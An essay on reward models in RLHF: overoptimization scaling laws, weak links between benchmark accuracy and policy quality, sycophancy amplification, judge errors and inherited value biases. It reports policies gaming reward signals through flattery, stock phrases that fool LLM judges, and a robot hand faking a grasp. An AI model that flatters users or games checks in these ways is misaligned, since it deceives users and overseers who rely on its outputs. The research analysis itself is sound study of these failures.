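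Benchmark scores are a much poorer guide to training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy that started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similar policies, with averages near 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models came from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy, or had learned from a different set of prompts. The team therefore advises builders to apply a leading model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the leading model.

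Other experiments also found a weak link. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the improvement in a trained policy, measured mainly by another reward model. For generative judges, *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and policy quality, but 0.95 for a score that also took the judges' reasons into account. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a weak correlation is unsurprising in such a narrow range. Raychev and colleagues' story judges and the two sizes of POLAR showed the same mismatch between accuracy and policy quality.

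*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) shows how an average can mislead. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and a mixture of checklists, overall ratings and programs scored 85.1. The policies trained with them averaged 44.2 and 49.9, respectively, on three tests. Most of that gap came from a test of exact instructions, where the policies scored 56.1 and 69.2. The mixture included programs that checked such instructions directly, so the relevant part of RewardBench 2 was more informative than the total. On writing, the policies were almost equal, at 58.7 and 59.3. A test close to the intended use can also help. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its scores track the quality of personalized responses much better than other benchmarks do, both in best-of-N sampling and in training.

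### Why accuracy on fixed comparisons misleads

Accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors do far more damage than others. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain an invented citation, and the preference model scores these responses above all others. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a response, so accuracy barely drops. Best-of-64 sampling would still return a response with an invented citation 47% of the time.

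A benchmark's responses stay fixed, while a policy's responses change as it trains. RewardBench 2's responses come from 20 models and some human writers. A policy in training moves towards whatever the preference model scores highly, which may be something none of those models or writers would have written. To test the preference model on such responses, researchers can sample from the partly trained policy and have people judge the results.

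When language models supply the labels, a preference model can get credit for sharing their mistakes. For example, if both models that judged RewardBench 2's factuality responses missed a false claim, a preference model that also missed it would be scored as correct. Malik and colleagues checked a sample by hand, which limits this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Using only the responses on which the two models agreed also removes many of the hard cases.

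When a test goes badly, there is usually more than one possible explanation. The table gives a way to tell them apart.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| High held-out accuracy, poor accuracy on new prompts | Shared prompts in the split, or training data too narrow | Split again by prompt and retrain; a large drop points to shared prompts |
| Accuracy stops rising at about 70% | Raters disagree, or the model is too weak | Have five people judge the pairs it gets wrong; clear majorities point to the model |
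| Predictions of 80% come true 65% of the time | Overconfidence everywhere, or on one type of prompt | Fit one temperature, then check each type separately |
| Longer responses score higher | The model overvalues length, or raters like it too | Show raters the same response with and without padding |
| Results get worse as N grows | Rare responses with inflated scores, or unreliable measurement of quality | Have people judge the top-scoring responses without seeing the scores |
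| Good benchmark scores, weak trained policy | Unfamiliar responses, or a fault in the training setup | Collect human comparisons of the policy's own responses; normal accuracy there points to the setup |

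## Using predicted approval as a target

A developer who uses a preference model to choose responses or train a policy is selecting for high scores. This favors good responses, but also responses that the model overrates.

### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a policy writes four responses, and the preference model's errors on them average zero.

| Response | True quality | Error | Predicted score |
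|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.3 |

Best-of-4 returns C, the response that the model overrates most. A, the best response, comes third.

To see what happens with more candidates, let true quality and error vary independently, each along a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model with errors of this size picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time, which is respectable by the standards of real preference models. For such errors, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true quality of a response with predicted score $s$ as

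$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Both variances are 1 here, so the winner is on average half as good as predicted. Even so, the builder still gets better responses by using more candidates.

Large errors can do harm even when they are rare. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that the model overrates, so that the response has a predicted score of 10 but a true quality of −2. That response is selected whenever it is among the candidates.

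| N | Winner's predicted score, ordinary errors only | Winner's true quality, ordinary errors only | Winner's true quality, with the rare fault |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

With 1,000 candidates, the result is worse than a response picked at random. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include the faulty kind of response, so an accuracy test would hardly show the problem.

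### Divergence and the first scaling laws

In best-of-N sampling, N shows how hard the builder is searching. Reinforcement learning has no N, so researchers measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$K = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the new one. If nothing has changed, $K$ is 0. If the starting policy gave a certain answer 10% of the time and the new one always gives it, $K$ is $\ln 10$, or 2.3. For best-of-N, the standard formula is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. A divergence budget is a limit that the builder sets on $K$.

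Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. Human labels would have cost too much, so a gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one. The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gain followed

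$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how soon the decline begins. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles the peak gain and lets the builder use four times the divergence before results get worse. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

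Larger preference models had a smaller $\beta$. Training on more comparisons also helped, but preference models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to responses unlike any in the preference model's training data. Larger policies gained less from optimization because they started better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence as those of smaller policies.

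Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no equally tidy formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

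$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

so at any moment either the data or the budget is the limit, and increasing the other brings little.

The proof treats each response's true quality as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The data limits the policy because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the builder knows nothing about the rest. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$, which is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$ above the mean.

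For the divergence budget, the proof starts from a policy whose choices don't depend on quality and whose average gain is zero. Moving the policy by a divergence of $K$ can raise the average gain by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

A builder can get close to these limits by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair once. This uses all $M$ comparisons and produces a complete ranking, from which the policy picks the top response its budget allows. Since $\ln\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\ln M$, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. If the labels are noisy, the builder can rank responses by the share of comparisons each one wins, and the errors shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

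Suppose a builder has a thousand comparisons and a divergence budget large enough that data is the limit. Then $\ln M$ is 6.9. With a million comparisons it is 13.8, and the gain is $\sqrt{13.8/6.9}$, or about 1.4, times as large. Increasing the gain by another factor of 1.4 would take a trillion comparisons. With best-of-19 sampling, however, $K$ is about 2, and the formula gives the same limit for a thousand comparisons as for a million.

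These figures assume that every compared response could answer every prompt. If only 1% could answer a given prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the theory's upper limit by a factor of 1.8, because the thousand would include so few relevant responses.

To test how the formula depends on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. It labeled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena 140K. They trained preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each model to choose among N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

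Curves of the form $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak. A method that imitates reinforcement learning by reweighting the sampled responses gave nearly the same fit. When the researchers drew the labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed a third of them, the curves still explained about 95% to 96%.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fit about as well (99.0% against 99.2%), and under that law a thousandfold increase in data would double the gain instead of multiplying it by 1.4. The square root fit better for the two larger models when the labels were clean. The fitted curves also include the constant $a$, so measured gains need not grow by exactly the theoretical ratio. The experiment increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts,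 and some of the benefit credited to $M$ may come from variety. The experiment did not test human labels or actual policy training.

In the theory, the gain levels off when the budget outgrows the data, but it never falls. The preference model in the proof scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, so it has no systematic errors for a search to exploit. Real preference models have such errors, and researchers have traced several to the raters or the base model.

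### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimization makes it more common. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers to a mistaken user agree with the mistake, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 1.1 points above every correcting one. Under the standard formula for the trained policy, $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, with $\beta = 1$, that gap triples the odds of agreement and raises the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 43%. Halving $\beta$, which lets the policy drift further from the original, multiplies the original odds by nine and raises the share to 69%. If the original policy never agreed with the mistake, the trained policy would not either.

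Strong optimization favors the answers with the highest predicted approval. If a few flattering answers score higher than every correction, enough optimization produces flattery even when corrections score higher on average.

One study tested how often reward models favor flattery by adding a cue to factual questions that suggested a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling produced more flattery on those questions and less on the others. A policy trained with reinforcement learning became more sycophantic overall.

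Shapira and colleagues trace the fault to the comparisons, in which a rater may prefer agreement because it seems more supportive or because the rater shares the user's false belief. They conjecture, but did not test, that shared false beliefs have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as in a public chat arena. But raters in the Community Alignment dataset chose the more agreeable response barely more often than the less agreeable one.

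The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 1.1 points returns the share of agreeing answers to 20% and otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to what training would have produced. The paper derives this penalty but does not test it, though it cites a 2024 study in which a similar one reduced flattery under best-of-N. Applying the penalty requires detecting both agreement and false beliefs, and a builder who could reliably detect false beliefs would need raters less.

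### Errors that raters miss

Raters can only reward accuracy they notice. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one that hedges, and that models therefore learn to sound certain. The paper does not measure this effect.

In a related task, *EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts find mistakes in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors planted in the assessments and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct assessments. They often recognized a problem without changing their own ratings, so a preference model trained on such ratings would learn little from the errors they noticed and nothing from the ones they missed.

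Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. When the whole answer was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. This is the rare fault from the example above, since a policy in training can find such a phrase by chance and then use it everywhere. One mathematics reward model had the opposite tendency, accepting only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39% of correct ones.

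*ContextRL* (2026) collected responses that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and its reward model recognized more of them when given more reference information. Detecting these responses matters because, as their share of a training set rose from zero to 30%, the resulting models did worse on most benchmarks, particularly those that test reasoning.

### Leanings inherited from pretraining

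A preference model gets some of its leanings from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, one developer had trained two models on the same comparisons, but the Gemma-based model ranked versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model preferred "Freedom".

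Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the prompt, models based on Llama favored words about individual achievement, such as "success", while models based on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Before any preference training, the underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words.

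The researchers then trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons, which did not close the gap between either model and Qwen. Another team's models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write.

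Few raters compare "Love" with "Freedom", so the comparison data don't settle which word a preference model scores higher, and the result depends on its base model. Two preference models can therefore have similar benchmark accuracy but push a policy in different directions on questions the data don't cover. Single words are an artificial test, though, and Christian and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that the base model has a similar influence on scores for longer answers. A developer with a choice of base models can train a preference model on each of two and have people judge the cases where the scores conflict most.

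### Remedies for unknown errors

Penalizing flattery addresses only that fault, and a builder rarely knows all of a model's faults. The usual general remedy is to penalize drift from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. With the penalty, the policy reached a higher predicted score at a given divergence, but no measurably higher gold score. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

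Collecting new comparisons from the partly trained policy addresses the cause more directly, because it trains the preference model on the responses it is about to misjudge. If a builder divides the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained preference model, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds about $0.69\,\beta d$. They did not run this experiment, and the formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. There is evidence that fresh labels can matter a great deal, since the 2017 Pong player learned never to score when all the comparisons were collected at the start.

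Averaging several judges helps less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading language models, used as judges, are equivalent to about two independent votes because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead adds training examples designed to counteract a particular bias, which again requires the builder to know what to look for.

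*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the recorded comparisons a second time, to check the preference model. The method starts with the model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new policy's responses to the old one's. It then corrects this estimate by the average gap between what people chose in the recorded comparisons and what the model predicted, giving more weight to responses that the new policy is more likely to write. If the model predicted that people would choose such responses 80% of the time and they did so only 65% of the time, the estimate falls. With enough data, the result is right if either the preference model or the estimate of the old policy's probabilities is right. But the correction needs recorded comparisons that include the kinds of responses the new policy writes. If the old policy almost never wrote them,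 there will be few or no such comparisons, and the weights become so large that the researchers have to cap them.

### Would a perfect predictor be a safe target?

Better data, larger models and fresh comparisons all make predictions more accurate. Some writers argue that making them accurate enough would solve the whole problem. If the predictor made no errors, a search would have none to exploit, and in the first table above it would return A. A model of human judgment would also cover all the considerations that nobody manages to write down as rules. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* adds that an AI able to simulate people's preferences already has most of the machinery needed to want to fulfill them. One objection is that a swindler also has to predict what people want. The essay answers that people often enjoy satisfying even a stranger's preferences, which suggests that the motive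 comes naturally with the understanding, at least in humans.

Biddulph (2026), in *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, proposes imitating a person instead of scoring outputs by predicted approval. An AI that acted as much like a particular human as possible would, in some sense, be "trivially aligned" to that human. Biddulph thinks that a pretrained language model is already a rough simulator of people and that some extra training could make it a robust simulator of one person. The proposal builds on Gwern's 2026 essay *Guardian Angels*, which recommends models that emulate a single user's personality and values. Gwern writes that this "weakly solves the principal-agent problem", the risk that someone who acts for you will pursue other aims. *Turing test passing AI implies aligned AI* extends the idea to a superintelligence made up of a large organization of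 simulated people.

Simulating a person and optimizing for that person's approval use similar forecasts in very different ways. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one. A perfect predictor scores the flattering answer 0.41 higher, and best-of-N sampling always chooses it over an honest answer that is otherwise equal. A simulator of someone who flatters 60% of the time would flatter 60% of the time. Perfect prediction removes the model's errors, but the search still amplifies the raters' errors. Shapira and colleagues similarly describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences, not a failure to model them.

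Deception is the clearest case. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A perfect predictor of those raters would have scored the trick as highly as a real grasp. Defenders can reply that the builder should predict better-informed judgments, and Skywork's annotators did produce far more useful labels when they could use search engines and language models. But the same problem remains for anything better-informed raters miss, and the experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors. A pure simulator does not search for ways to fool anyone, but it would lose that advantage if its developer then trained it to score higher. Biddulph's argument assumes a world in which the most capable AIs are all pure simulators.

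A second objection is that people's judgments differ from their values. Raters approve of things they would reject on reflection, just as users click on things they regret, and people who know what is right don't always do it. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* argues that human-like models would likewise understand human ethics in detail but could not be relied on to obey them under pressure. It replies that such models would also have roughly human abilities, so the police and the courts could control them much as they control people. That reply is more reassuring about one simulated person working at human speed than about Biddulph's simulators, which he assumes will be faster and cheaper than people and able to run in many copies. Biddulph also warns that powerful human simulators could still be very harmful and destabilizing.

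Correcting people's mistakes while keeping their values requires telling the two apart, which behavior alone does not allow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on this problem by Armstrong and Mindermann, "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents." For example, a rater who keeps choosing the longer answer may value thoroughness, or she may value accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it. Both explanations predict the same choices, so a million more comparisons of the same kind would not decide between them, even though what the policy should write depends on which one is true.

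Builders can also experiment: if a rater prefers the longer of two answers, they can tell her that it contains an error and see whether she changes her mind. If she does, she probably cared about accuracy. Such experiments narrow the possibilities, but they assume that her second judgment is closer to her values than her first. That is plausible when she has learned a fact and much less so when she has heard a persuasive speech, and builders can't determine from comparisons where to draw the line. A simulator doesn't require them to draw it, because it copies her values and mistakes together.

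The available evidence also suggests that near-perfect simulation is a long way off. The test in *Turing test passing AI implies aligned AI* requires that no detector, even one using an enormous amount of computation, could tell the simulated person from the real one. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o named a participant's favorite of four models between 32% and 40% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but they would have to improve enormously to meet that standard.

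Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with quite alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This suggests that a preference model may only need to predict well on the responses that a policy will actually produce. The builder can test for that with samples from the policy, but has to repeat the test as training continues.
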